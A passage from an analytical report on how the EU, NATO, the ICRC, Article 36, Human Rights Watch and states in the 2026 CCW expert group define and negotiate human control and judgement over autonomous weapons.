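The functional definition avoids the problem by leaving the requirement for human control to the rules, and a government then has to show that its weapon meets the standard. This definition is less useful to campaigners than the Parliament's version, because "autonomous weapon" no longer means something objectionable in itself.

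### What EU diplomats have said in Geneva and New York

Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief, set out the EU's shared diplomatic position to the Parliament the day before it voted on the first resolution. According to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), humans must make the decisions on the use of lethal force, exert control over the weapons they use, and remain accountable for decisions over life and death. The EU also wanted any measures to leave civilian research alone.

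The wording had changed by 2025. The European Union's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW parties in November with Norway, Ukraine and six other countries, says that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" must be retained over these weapons. It adds that humans must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force, and gives compliance with international law and "relevant ethical considerations" as the reasons. The EU used the same wording that year in a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

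The later sentence omits the express requirement that humans make the decisions, although being accountable for a decision suggests that somebody made it. "Context-appropriate" also allows a commander to exercise control through settings and planning. In wording, this is a retreat from 2018. But the expert group was already negotiating from the same formula, and the EU wanted results by the end of 2026. An EU position also has to suit governments as far apart as Austria, which preferred "meaningful", and the eastern members that stress operational context. Adopting the chair's words was probably the easiest way to satisfy all of them.

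The newer sentence avoids the circularity, because if people can retain control over a lethal autonomous weapon, lack of control cannot be part of its definition.

In September 2026 the EU welcomed the expert group's agreed elements as "an important milestone", according to the UN transcript, but did not restate any formula for control. The UN disarmament office's list of papers for the group's 2026 sessions includes none from the EU (UNODA, 2026). Some member states went further individually. Ireland said the outcome was less ambitious than it had wished, but welcomed progress in defining the human element needed to comply with the law, and called for negotiations to start.

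As an observer at these meetings, the EU cannot block consensus, although its member states can. Its statements have political weight but create no legal duty to control a weapon in a particular way. The November decision to develop an instrument gave the EU part of what it had asked for, and the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews reported.

### The European Defence Fund: a binding rule about money

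The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development, with a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Under Article 10(6) of its legal basis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons are ineligible if the weapons are "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in "strikes against humans". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a policy note for the organisation Article 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding act at international level to explicitly address autonomy in weapons.

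A consortium that breaks the rule cannot lawfully receive the money. The rule covers applicants from the EU, Norway and the other EFTA members of the European Economic Area and, since an amendment of December 2025, Ukraine. Constant Russian jamming gives Ukrainian drone makers a strong reason to want weapons that can finish an attack without an operator.

The regulation requires only the *possibility* of control, so a weapon can meet the requirement regardless of how soldiers use it. A drone with an operator-approval mode and a fully autonomous mode might pass, even if an army always used the autonomous one. Summaries tend to omit that only the possibility is required. Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that funding depends on "the presence of meaningful human control", which would be a much stronger condition.

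The limit to strikes against humans matters even more. A weapon designed to attack radars, tanks or ships seems to fall outside the rule, even though people may be inside or beside the target, because the rule is more naturally read as covering weapons that target people as such. A European company could therefore probably seek funding for a radar-seeking munition without showing that anyone could control the choice of each radar. The regulation does not settle which reading is right, however, and one could argue that a strike on a crewed vehicle is a strike against its crew. The article also expressly leaves open funding for early warning systems and for countermeasures for defensive purposes.

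The regulation also does not define meaningful human control. One of its 24 definitions is of "control", but it means decisive influence over a legal entity, which matters for keeping foreign-owned companies out. The consortium assesses the ethics of its own proposal, and the Commission then screens it with the help of independent experts, some of whom must know defence ethics. The Commission must reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable. The regulation sets no standard of human control for this screening, so the experts can choose whether to apply a serious one.

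The rule also applies only to projects that the fund supports. A member state can develop an ineligible weapon with its own money, and the regulation does not affect national export policy. The fund also supports components and technologies, so companies might develop a targeting sensor with EU money and later fit it to a weapon that the EU would not have funded. Whether the rule would apply in that case depends on how the Commission defines the project at the start.

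Article 10(6) separately excludes products that international law prohibits. According to a recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, eligibility should also follow developments in international law. If the CCW parties concluded a protocol banning certain autonomous weapons, the ban could take effect in EU funding without an amendment. But the fund's term ends on 31 December 2027, while the work in Geneva runs through 2028, so the EU would have to write both rules into whatever replaces the fund.

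### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, describes human oversight in far more detail than any of these texts, but it does not apply to weapons. Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The drafters reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

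The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to armies and border police must comply with the Act for police use but not for military use.

Article 14 sets oversight requirements for "high-risk" civilian systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assist in medical diagnosis. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Most of the article's specific requirements have some counterpart in the texts on weapons.

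| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | Nearest provision for weapons | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The US directive's trained operators and understandable interface | Understanding carries over fully; monitoring needs a working link to the weapon |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the machine | Article 36's objection to pressing a button when prompted | It applies directly to an operator who approves strikes, less to a crew that launches and leaves |
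| Interpret the system's output correctly | The same interface requirement | It helps only if the weapon reports a target before it strikes |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | The duty under IHL to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | The decision not to launch always remains; overriding requires time and a link |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | China's requirement that people can suspend acceptable weapons at any time | It needs a weapon that can abort; "safe" is harder to define for an armed munition in flight |

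Article 14's requirements about understanding a system transfer best to weapons, because a commander can meet them before launch. Its requirements about intervention transfer only to weapons that stay in contact with an operator. The article assumes that people can watch a system and interrupt it while it operates. A hospital or an employer usually can, but an enemy may deliberately jam the link to a weapon.

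Article 14 lacks some of what the law of war requires. The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while a weapon is meant to do harm, so its user must decide whether that harm is lawful. Article 14 does not require anyone to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, or to limit a system to an area that a commander has assessed, so a weapon with an excellent interface and stop button could still be in the wrong place.

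One provision is stricter than anything in the EU's texts on weapons. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. No EU law requires even one person to confirm the target of an autonomous weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, since a ship's crew facing a missile lacks the time for a second opinion that a police officer usually has, but many planned strikes are not that urgent.

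According to UNODA, PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, held an event during the expert group's last session that compared the EU and South Korean AI laws to see how "human judgment and control" might work in practice. The event's title referred to the "retreat from 'meaningful'".

### Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa

Other regions have been clearer than the EU about wanting a treaty. In February 2023, governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, and issued a communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They considered meaningful human control essential to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to preserve individual accountability and state responsibility. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) made a similar declaration that September.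 West African governments followed with a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

All three are political declarations. They endorse meaningful human control as a principle but set no duties for commanders or weapon designers, so they add little to the definition of control. They mainly address legal force. In its 2025 statement to the First Committee, the European Union welcomed progress on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", while these governments had already said that it should be a treaty. The EU's international position is therefore more cautious than theirs, but its internal rules are more binding because these governments have no equivalent of the Defence Fund rule.

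The regional groups have since worked together in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript of the expert group's final session, Algeria delivered a joint statement for the African parties, and Brazil delivered another, drafted with Ireland and Norway, for 47 states. Both statements called for negotiations on an instrument.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

Most EU members also belong to NATO, which adopted an artificial intelligence strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, as the law firm CMS notes. The strategy contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These principles are political commitments among the allies, not treaty obligations.

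The principles cover military AI in general, from logistics to targeting, so they are wider than a rule on autonomous weapons. They are also narrower, because a radar-seeking munition with simple, fixed programming might not count as AI. Their language is close to the American directive's. The allies promise appropriate judgement and care, along with clear human responsibility, but do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". This lets Germany and the United States accept the same text without settling their disagreement.

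Governability comes closest to requiring control. It calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This would help if somebody noticed in time that a weapon's seeker had begun to follow the wrong signal, but not if the weapon worked as intended and struck a radar beside a clinic that the crew had never considered.

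## The Red Cross and humanitarian campaigners

Governments mostly define control by what people must do with a weapon, while the ICRC starts from what the weapon does and what its users must be able to foresee and limit. The ICRC reads international humanitarian law as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Campaigners share most of the ICRC's aims, but Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty to ban any weapon that inherently lacks meaningful human control.

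Neither the ICRC nor the campaigners can bind any state, but the ICRC's opinions are influential. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that its positions had greatly affected earlier talks on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

### From critical functions to a call for new law

For a Geneva meeting in April 2016, ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC kept the definition broad so that states could study how armed forces control existing weapons, such as missile defences.

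The ICRC asked whether the control people exercise when they develop a weapon and decide to activate it could make up for having little or no control while it operates and picks its targets. It gave no general answer. A stationary missile-defence system that fires at one kind of target, in uncluttered surroundings and for a limited time, might be predictable enough for the earlier control to suffice, but a mobile weapon that hunts several kinds of target across a wide and crowded area might not be. The ICRC did say that some human control over attacks was "inherent in, and required to ensure compliance with" the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

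Four years later, a joint project with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced a more practical report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), which sorted control measures into three types. The report is not the official position of either organisation, but the ICRC's later proposals use much the same measures.

| Type of control | Measures it includes | What a crew might do at the dawn launch |
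|---|---|---|
| The weapon's parameters of use | Limits on targets, tasks, area, duration and effects; deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms | Restrict the weapon to one type of military radar, a marked area and a two-hour search |
| The environment | Using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out | Choose open sea or empty desert |
| Human-machine interaction | Supervising the weapon and intervening where necessary | Keep a data link open and call the weapon off if civilians appear |

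The report drew on a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Some of the experts there thought that more sophisticated weapons would eventually need less control from their users. Others thought that IHL requires human judgement about values and context, however good the machine becomes. According to Boulanin and colleagues, both groups accepted all three types of control as a minimum.

Agreeing on the types of control is easier than agreeing on how much of each to require. An attacker usually cannot fence off enemy territory, and the enemy may jam the data link, so a crew may have to rely almost entirely on the weapon's settings. The scheme does not specify how restrictive those settings must be in that case.

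Until 2021 the ICRC left open whether limits on autonomous weapons should be law, policy standards or shared practices. On 12 May that year, the ICRC (2021) asked states to adopt binding rules. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and requirements for supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

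The ICRC worried that armed forces could easily make remote-controlled weapons autonomous. Many of these weapons could already identify and track targets, so a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them fire without human approval.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, its proposed rules are meant to ensure that people retain sufficient control and judgement in the use of force, but none of them simply orders people to keep "human control". A government could therefore accept them all without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means, though it would still have to settle the meaning of other words. One expert told Defense One to expect arguments about what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon, and the ICRC itself accepts that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree. Its first prohibition therefore depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

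The ICRC also answered the claim that autonomous weapons will comply with the law better than people do. It pointed out that people use both autonomous and other weapons, so the fair comparison is between attacks on targets that people chose and attacks on targets that they did not specifically choose. It expects autonomous weapons to make existing difficulties worse, because their users know less about each strike. This comparison is right, but the result probably varies with the weapon and the place. For example, a munition that homes on a radar's signal may do less harm than an artillery barrage on the radar's suspected position.

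### Control over effects

The ICRC stated its central thesis most plainly in the expert group's final session in 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that IHL requires people "to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", and agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that it does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

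This is a good answer to the American argument about the artillery shell. A gun crew knows roughly where and when its shell will land and can find out what is there, so it controls the effects by aiming. The crew of a radar-seeking weapon does not aim at any particular radar, so it has to limit the effects in some other way.

No rule of IHL mentions "control over effects" by name. The ICRC derives it from duties that attackers already have:

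- To respect distinction, they need a weapon that they can direct at a specific military objective.
- They must not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as IHL requires, so they need some means of limiting them.
- To judge proportionality beforehand, they need to anticipate what the weapon will do.
- Because of the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack, a decision made at launch may not be the last one they owe.

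These duties still apply when the user does not know which object will trigger the strike. The ICRC says that using a weapon without being able to understand or predict its effects is "tantamount to blind firing". The user therefore has to limit the targets, area and period until a person can realistically assess every strike that remains possible. On this account, limits that people set beforehand are themselves a form of control.

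The ICRC's delegate shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should extend to carrying out the attack, not just to determining that it will be lawful. This concern is close to Pakistan's distinction between taking care and having the capacity to act.

The thesis also leaves less room for unsupervised weapons than it first seems to. In its December 2025 paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, the ICRC says that designers need to let users monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, which amounts to direct control. Where this is not feasible, it would accept a weapon that destroys or neutralises itself, with a backup that deactivates it. This is a weak substitute, because a mechanism that disarms the weapon after its search cannot prevent a strike at noon on a radar beside a clinic. The limits on area and duration would have to prevent that strike. The ICRC does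 not regard such mechanisms, or instructions issued in advance, as sufficient precautions on their own.

### Why the ICRC still wants a treaty

The ICRC argues that a new treaty is needed even if existing law already requires control over effects, mainly because states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules. States party to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, but each applies its own reading of the law. One government might find a nine-hour search over a populated area unlawful, while another approves it with a warning in the manual. A treaty would give developers and commanders a common list of limits.

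The ICRC also says that IHL does not resolve every concern, particularly the ethical objection that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC sets ethics aside and argues from law, but the ban it proposes on targeting people rests partly on ethical concerns.

It also argues for acting early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had fielded either. They moved more slowly on landmines, agreeing on restrictions in 1980 and tightening them in 1996. Most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997, but by then the mines had done great harm, and some military powers still refuse to give them up.

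States banned blinding lasers before they were used in war. That precedent fits only part of the ICRC's proposals, because armed forces have used autonomous weapons against missiles and radars for years. It fits the proposed ban on targeting people much better, because in 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from landmines.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the group's draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It urged states to keep the draft's characterisation of autonomous weapons, its ban on using them when users cannot anticipate and limit their effects, its measures for human judgement and control, and its testing requirements.

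The ICRC also proposed that states prohibit weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It further proposed restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that had appeared in earlier drafts. It wanted both additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. It was also concerned that police forces and armed groups would acquire anti-personnel systems once armies had developed them.

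### Law, interpretation and policy

The main objection to the ICRC's approach is that it adds policy to the law and presents it as interpretation. Israel came close to making this objection in the expert group's final session, although it was responding to the chair's draft and did not name the ICRC. Its delegate said that judgement and control are "not themselves a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of complying with its rules. Israel considers existing law sufficient and regards the draft's measures as practical tools to use where appropriate. Canada's delegate likewise denied that the measures are existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC's delegate had just told the same meeting that all the measures are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary.

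The ICRC's delegate replied to this kind of criticism in advance, arguing that control over effects is not a new rule because existing rules already require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The measures set no maximum area or duration, and some require only that users be able to do something, not that they do it every time. They also reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones.

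This is a convincing defence of the central thesis, because nobody can obey the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects without some control over effects. The ICRC has therefore named a requirement already implicit in the law. The defence of the list of measures is less convincing, because armed forces often do more than the law requires. Their practice is evidence of a legal duty only if they follow it because they believe the law requires it.

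The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on whether an attack begins when the weapon is activated or only when it finds a target. In support of activation, it notes that the amended CCW protocol on mines applies several rules from the moment someone lays the mine. The analogy is sensible, but states have not adopted it for autonomous weapons in general.

The objection mostly does not apply to the two additions, because the ICRC proposes them as rules "additional and complementary to existing IHL". A force that used an autonomous weapon against soldiers at a remote desert post might not break any current rule. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where such use would not carry a significant risk of violations. That risk is a good reason to make a rule, but it does not show that the rule already exists.

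The ICRC could distinguish more clearly between limits that existing law already requires and limits that would be new. In its 2025 paper, it says that its recommendations are grounded in existing law and that rigorous reviews should already lead states to impose "many of these limits", but it doesn't specify which ones. Governments that dislike the proposals can then dismiss all of them as policy rather than law. They can also argue that nobody would ask for a new limit if the law already contained it. The ICRC tries to guard against this by insisting that new rules would complement existing ones rather than replace them.

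### Article 36's four elements

Article 36 prepared its own account of control for the Geneva meeting of April 2016. The Article 36 paper proposes four key elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users can expect the weapon to respond in certain ways and can understand how it works. It is not prone to failure, and when it does fail it avoids causing unacceptable outcomes.
- Accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings. The commander needs to know which objects will match the target profile, how the weapon applies force, whether civilians are present and which consequences to avoid.
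- Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention. A person decides to activate the weapon while the information is still current, and may need to be able to stop it if it operates for a long time.
- Accountability to a certain standard. This covers the commander responsible for the attack, and also the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

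The ICRC's 2016 paper lists very similar considerations, which it attributes to others: predictability, reliability, human intervention, knowledge and accountability. In the ICRC's later thesis, most of these are ways to control effects. Accountability fits least well, because a court can punish a commander for an attack that no one controlled. Article 36 includes accountability because it regards control as a property of the whole system around a weapon, not only of the weapon or its operator.

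Each element is a matter of degree. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or longer period makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces control, although a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. The crew at the dawn launch might know its weapon thoroughly and be fully accountable for using it, yet its information about the area could be badly out of date by noon. Article 36 says each element needs a test of sufficiency but does not set one, so a government could endorse all four elements and still approve the launch.

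Article 36 is stricter than the ICRC about weapons that can strike repeatedly. It says a person must make a new legal judgement before a machine moves from one attack to the next. The ICRC treats every engagement as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so a commander may judge them all together beforehand. It would limit the number of engagements to contain the risk.

This is also why Article 36 doubts that national weapon reviews are enough. If autonomous weapons gradually broaden what lawyers count as a single attack, reviewers will test new weapons against that looser standard.

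Despite these differences, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the 2021 position as a significant development, for both its call for new law and the structure of its proposed rules.

### The demand for an express ban

Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, of which Article 36 is a founding member, agree with the ICRC on many points. In a statement on the chair's rolling text (the successive drafts of elements for an instrument), Human Rights Watch endorsed the campaign's comments and added its own. Like the ICRC, it asked for a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its reasons for the ban included algorithmic bias, the loss of human dignity and legal risks.

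The draft required people to preserve judgement and control, but Human Rights Watch objected that it did not make clear that a weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal. It asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control. A ban could stop a state from developing and stockpiling these weapons, while a duty on users would leave it free to do both and argue later about how to use them.

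Human Rights Watch was willing to accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in place of "meaningful human control". It may be conceding more than it intends, because the phrase, like the British formula, lets each government judge the context for itself.

The demand avoids the circularity found in both the European Parliament's definition and Human Rights Watch's own 2016 definition. In its statement on the rolling text, Human Rights Watch accepted most of the draft's separate description of the weapons and put the lack of control into the prohibition. It still wanted to delete the word "lethal" and worried that governments could use the word "identify" to limit which weapons are covered.

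The ICRC does not call for a general ban of this kind. According to its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all of them. The ICRC's proposals would still cover many uncontrollable weapons, because a weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit fails its test of predictability. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch differ most over a weapon that behaves predictably but gives its users few ways to restrict it, such as a reliable tank-hunter that cannot be recalled or set to search a smaller area. Human Rights Watch could class that weapon as inherently uncontrolled and call for a ban, while the ICRC would probably allow it for a short mission in empty desert.

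A radar-seeking weapon with adjustable limits could pass both the Human Rights Watch and ICRC tests. Human Rights Watch would have to show that the weapon inherently lacked human control, not just that a crew had set its limits too loosely. The ICRC would assess the particular launch. Under its proposed rules, a nine-hour search over a city would be unlawful even if the same weapon were acceptable at sea.

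## Human judgement: what a person must decide

Almost every text on autonomous weapons requires a person to judge something, including those from governments that dislike the word "control". Some texts require judgement about a single object, such as the radar on a particular hill, while others require it about a whole attack, including every strike the weapon could make. A government may also count the earlier decision that a type of weapon is fit for a type of situation. A crew can therefore meet one text's requirement without making the kind of decision another requires.

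### A target, an attack or a type of use

The European Parliament's 2021 resolution is the clearest demand for human judgement about each target, since it called for a person to make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. Germany also insists that humans make life-and-death decisions, but it accepts that people can exercise control through a weapon's design.

A duty to judge each object would drastically affect the weapons under discussion in Geneva, because the expert group's characterisation excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, Norway's delegate gave the example of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. A weapon that selects targets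 within a category, such as enemy vehicles in general, stays within the characterisation. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put much the same understanding on record three days later, shortly before the group adopted its report.

Requiring a person to choose every object the weapon attacks would therefore rule out using these weapons autonomously. That requirement is coherent for campaigners who want a ban, but a government that wants to regulate the weapons and keep some of them has to require judgement about something broader than the individual object.

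Choosing the target may not be enough either. Israel's delegate argued that once people have determined the target, they have already made the critical judgement. Brazil's delegate worried about weapons aimed at a known target in circumstances that nobody could predict. Brazil's argument is stronger, because a commander may correctly identify a tank in a field and launch at it, and the tank may be parked outside a school when the weapon arrives. The tank is still a military objective, but the commander's assessment of proportionality no longer holds.

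Most governments that explain their position in detail ask for judgement about the attack. The British delegate derived this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires people to judge an attack's expected effects and military advantage. The French delegate said that commanders must be able to anticipate that a weapon's effects will fall on a specific military objective and that incidental harm will stay limited. The ICRC's account of control over effects requires the person to consider every strike that remains possible.

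The United States listed an assessment of anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, among three measures it considers always necessary under the rules on attacks. But it rejected a duty to determine specifically that each use will comply with the law, regarding this as neither required by existing law nor always practicable. In practice the two requirements differ fairly little, because an officer who has estimated the civilian harm must still conclude, under the rule of proportionality, that it is not excessive before launching.

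Czechia's delegate gave the fullest defence of judgement about types of use. On this view, people exercise judgement during legal review and testing, and when they set the permissible target profile, the area and the conditions for activation. They need not do it again immediately before each engagement. But the delegate added that people must still decide whether to employ the weapon in the particular operation, and that software does not make the legal assessment by classifying objects.

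| What the person judges | The decision about a radar-seeking weapon | Where the requirement appears |
|---|---|---|
| A single object | This radar, where it now stands, is a lawful target | The European Parliament's 2021 resolution |
| An attack | The strikes that the weapon could make in this area and period would be lawful | The ICRC's reading of IHL; Article 36's demand, with a new judgement before each further attack; the British account of anticipated effects |
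| A type of use | This model may hunt military radars in conditions of this kind | National weapon reviews; the senior approvals under the US directive; part of Czechia's account |

The US directive's main formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", could refer to all of the rows, so it does not fit in any single one. That breadth is part of its appeal to the department that wrote it.

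Someone has to judge the type of use in advance, because a launch crew cannot test a seeker. But nobody can complete a proportionality assessment at that stage, without knowing the day or the operation. Existing law therefore requires a judgement about the particular attack, though states disagree about how large an attack may be. Bangladesh's delegate made a related point when asking for more than a general legal assessment.

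### How "human" moved from one noun to the other

The phrase that states disputed in September 2026 was already a compromise. Belgium and Sweden reminded the group that many governments had given up "meaningful human control" to accept "context-appropriate human judgement and control". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, described its wording as provisional, since nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. By the summer, the draft report referred only to "human judgement and control".

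On 1 September the chair proposed writing "control and human judgement" instead, after several delegations told him that putting "human" before "control" was unclear. To balance the change, he offered a second sentence, under which human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. He presented the two sentences as a package.

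Israel supported the new order because it did not want the phrase to suggest continuous supervision. Britain supported it because it also counts technical limits and testing as controls. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting, the British delegate also wanted the paragraph to introduce "measures of control", the means by which people put their legal judgements into effect. The American delegate added that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have contained automated controls for decades. A timer that disarms a munition after two hours would be an example, since it limits the weapon without anyone acting at the time.

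Portugal objected that control has to be human too, and that the new phrase could be read as allowing control with no human in the loop. Its delegate acknowledged that the second sentence already captured much of this concern and said Portugal could accept the text. In its written statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch strongly recommended linking "human" to both nouns. Panama connected human control with responsibility for war crimes and preferred the original wording, but would accept the new one with Ireland's amendments.

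Egypt's delegate opposed the change, arguing that people first judge what the law requires, then use control to put that judgement into effect. On this view, if control comes first, a government could treat a weapon as compliant because it has good technical controls, and human judgement becomes an afterthought. Egypt preferred no agreement to a text without the substance that had justified the exercise. Sri Lanka's delegate said that liability for war crimes depends on what a person knew and intended, which is harder for prosecutors to establish if the commander's role was only technical oversight.

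The disagreement did not simply split supporters of a treaty from opponents. China was willing to return to "human judgement and control", although it regards judgement as part of control rather than something that comes before it. South Korea and Australia welcomed the new order, while Germany preferred the old one but cared more about the paragraphs' content.

Germany was right about that. A timer does not choose its own setting, so the American example does not show that control is possible without people. But the wording "control and human judgement" does little harm if the next sentence specifies that humans exercise the control. Canada and Italy would accept the new word order provided that sentence stayed, and Greece accepted it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

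States then objected to the second sentence for opposite reasons. The chair had written its condition to reassure New Zealand, Norway and Pakistan, but they feared that a finding of compliance before launch would satisfy it, whatever the weapon did afterwards. Israel and the United States thought that requiring such a finding went beyond existing law.

### Ireland's proposal

Ireland accepted the new word order and rewrote what followed. Its text stated that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and need not exercise constant direct control. Either way, it required them to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances of use, and to remain able to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation.

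This separates two duties that the chair's sentence had combined. The second matches Pakistan's distinction between care and the capacity to act, and either a boundary set beforehand or a command to abort could fulfil it. Ireland did not want one determination before activation to replace human judgement indefinitely. It also argued that the new word order was acceptable only if the practical measures listed later in the draft remained mandatory, because otherwise the text would merely restate IHL.

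Mexico was prepared to accept the inverted phrase within the Irish text. Brazil, Panama and Colombia supported the proposal, and Austria saw it as a possible way to bridge differing positions. France found several of its ideas promising, including that commanders act on their judgement. Germany called its core simpler than the chair's version but wanted to drop "throughout the operation of the system", which it thought could still imply constant oversight. Finland had the same concern. Israel had serious concerns about the whole proposal, and South Korea said it needed more time to understand the idea of retention.

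Singapore's delegate raised two practical objections. The first was that an air-defence system may have only seconds to meet incoming threats, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The second was that the text should refer to "anticipated" effects, because the law assesses a decision by what the attacker could expect. The second objection is plainly correct, and the text is easy to fix. Norway answered the first by reading the Irish clause more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply its result to the weapon at that point.

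Norway also proposed its own version, which differed from Ireland's in one verb. Under the Irish text people must *retain* the necessary judgement, and under the Norwegian text they must *make* the necessary judgements, including when changing circumstances require a reassessment. An operator who could think about a strike but never does has arguably retained judgement but has not made a judgement.

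### What the group adopted

That Tuesday evening, the chair told delegates that they were not in a comfortable position on these paragraphs. Informal talks continued on Wednesday, and on Thursday he circulated a revised draft that he said reflected those talks. The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday, 4 September.

The adopted text makes both control and human judgement necessary for complying with the law. Accounts of its exact wording differ on whether "human" describes control as well as judgement, a point states had argued about. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the requirement as "human control and judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate, speaking shortly before the adoption, referred to the text's mentions of "control and human judgment".

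The Turkish delegate's version is probably closer to the adopted words. She had reason to be exact because she was going through the text by paragraph number to record her government's reservations, while Human Rights Watch was summarising the outcome for general readers. The transcript is unofficial and machine-made, so it may contain wrong words, but the software is unlikely to have reordered a phrase that had been in dispute all week. The supporters of the inversion therefore seem to have got the word order they wanted.

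The chair, Ireland, Norway and Israel all proposed sentences in which human beings exercise control. If the final text kept any of these, a government could not rely on word order to argue that a machine may control itself. Human Rights Watch welcomed the affirmation of human control and judgement but said that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text.

### Which law the person applies

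The chair's proposal of 1 September broadened the standard by which a person would judge an attack, from IHL alone in the earlier draft to "applicable international law, in particular IHL".

Portugal, Brazil, Chile and Ukraine were among those who supported the wider reference to international law. Portugal's delegate listed international criminal law, the law of state responsibility and human rights law, which also applies in armed conflict. Ukraine added the law of the sea, air and space. It also pointed out that the duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I already covers any applicable rule of international law, not just international humanitarian law. Chile was thinking of uses outside armed conflict, including policing. Human Rights Watch welcomed the wording because it recognised several relevant bodies of law.

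Türkiye and Israel wanted to return to IHL because other bodies of law were not designed to regulate hostilities. The United States was concerned instead that a broad reference might suggest that control and human judgement derive from international law in general, which could give them a legal status that Washington denies they have. It proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble.

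The American phrase was clever because delegations that disagreed about human rights law could all accept it. Britain, Canada, India and South Korea supported it or were open to it. Norway still preferred the chair's wording but thought the American phrase meant much the same, since it would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair aligned the paragraph on the legal standard with the preamble in the revised draft of 3 September, then adjusted the paragraph on human judgement to match. The adopted standard is therefore probably the law applicable in armed conflict, which is wider than IHL but narrower than the chair's original proposal.

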